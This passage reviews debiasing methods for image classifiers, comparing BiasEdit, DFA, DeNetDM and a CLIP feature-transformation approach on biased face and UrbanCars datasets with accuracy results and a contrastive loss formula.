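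BiasEdit's advantage was smaller on ordinary web images. Seo and colleagues trained classifiers to tell doctors from nurses in a set of pictures where most doctors were men and most nurses were women. BiasEdit raised accuracy from 43.98 to 53.08 percent on images that conflicted with this pattern, but lowered it from 92.42 to 88.34 percent on images that matched it. The average of the two rose by only 2.5 points, and DeNetDM raised it by about half as much.

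### Age and gender

Lee and colleagues say that age and gender are hard for DFA to separate. Both affect the same parts of a face, and men's faces age differently from women's, whereas a digit's colour and shape can vary independently.

A further reason seems to be that gender is not much easier to learn than age. When trained without conflicting images, the plain network got 37.96 percent of conflicting faces right, compared with 0.56 percent of conflicting digits. It therefore classified more than a third of these faces by age rather than gender, even though the two always agreed in training. A bias branch that learns the easier attribute will then pick up some of both, which would also explain why DFA's bias classifier predicted gender no better than chance in Lee and colleagues' own test.

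DFA's record on faces is correspondingly weak. It beat plain training by 7 points on BFFHQ in the original paper, but trailed it by 3 in Seo and colleagues' test with realistic checkpoints. Li and colleagues built another face dataset in which both gender and glasses correlate with age. DFA scored 64.19 percent on it and plain training scored 74.31, although the plain network again had the advantage of ImageNet weights.

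### Methods without a second branch

The newest competing methods, such as BiasEdit, get their information about the bias from large pretrained models and then train a single classifier. At a conflict ratio of 1 percent and with realistic checkpoints, BiasEdit scored 69.40 percent on conflicting faces, compared with 59.53 percent for DeNetDM and 51.48 percent for DFA.

Mertia and colleagues propose another method, which needs neither bias names nor a language model. They found that CLIP's features change almost as much with the background as with the class. The average cosine similarity between two UrbanCars images is 0.630 when they share both class and background, 0.589 when only the background differs, and 0.584 when only the class differs. Images from different classes that have very similar CLIP features therefore tend to share a bias. The background, the second object or both match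 in 18.1 percent of all cross-class pairs, but in 94.8 percent of the 986 most similar ones.

The method learns a single matrix W that transforms the frozen features. If s is the cosine similarity of a pair after the transformation, the loss is

L = mean over P of max(0, s − m_push) + mean over Q of max(0, m_pull − s).

P contains very similar pairs from different classes, and Q contains dissimilar pairs from the same class. The first term pushes the pairs in P apart until their similarity falls to m_push, and the second pulls the pairs in Q together until their similarity rises to m_pull. A linear classifier then trains on the transformed features as usual.

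Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 38.71 to 81.18 percent, averaged over three runs. In single runs, the push alone gave 48.39 percent, the pull alone 6.45 and the combination 83.87, so both terms were necessary. The method still needs conflicting images, because two images from different classes can share a bias only if that bias is unusual for one of the classes. Mertia and colleagues chose the similarity thresholds for each dataset on a validation set, but do not say whether they used worst-group accuracy to do so.

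The choice of pretrained model mattered about as much as the debiasing. The table shows worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars for three frozen models. Each result comes from a single run.

| Frozen model | Ordinary linear classifier | With the learned transformation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.71 | 83.87 |
| SigLIP | 62.90 | 87.10 |
| DINOv3 | 80.65 | 83.87 |

Replacing CLIP with DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, gained 42 points with no debiasing at all.

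An ordinary linear classifier on frozen CLIP features also does well on BFFHQ. At a conflict ratio of 0.5 percent, Mertia and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 78.00 percent for it and 84.00 percent with their transformation. The published scores on conflicting faces are 63.87 percent for DFA and 75.7 percent for DeNetDM. The comparison is unequal because these two methods trained a much smaller network on the biased faces alone, while CLIP had learned about faces from a vast number of other pictures. CLIP itself also shows the bias. When it classified the same faces by comparing them with text descriptions, its worst-group accuracy was 37.60 percent.
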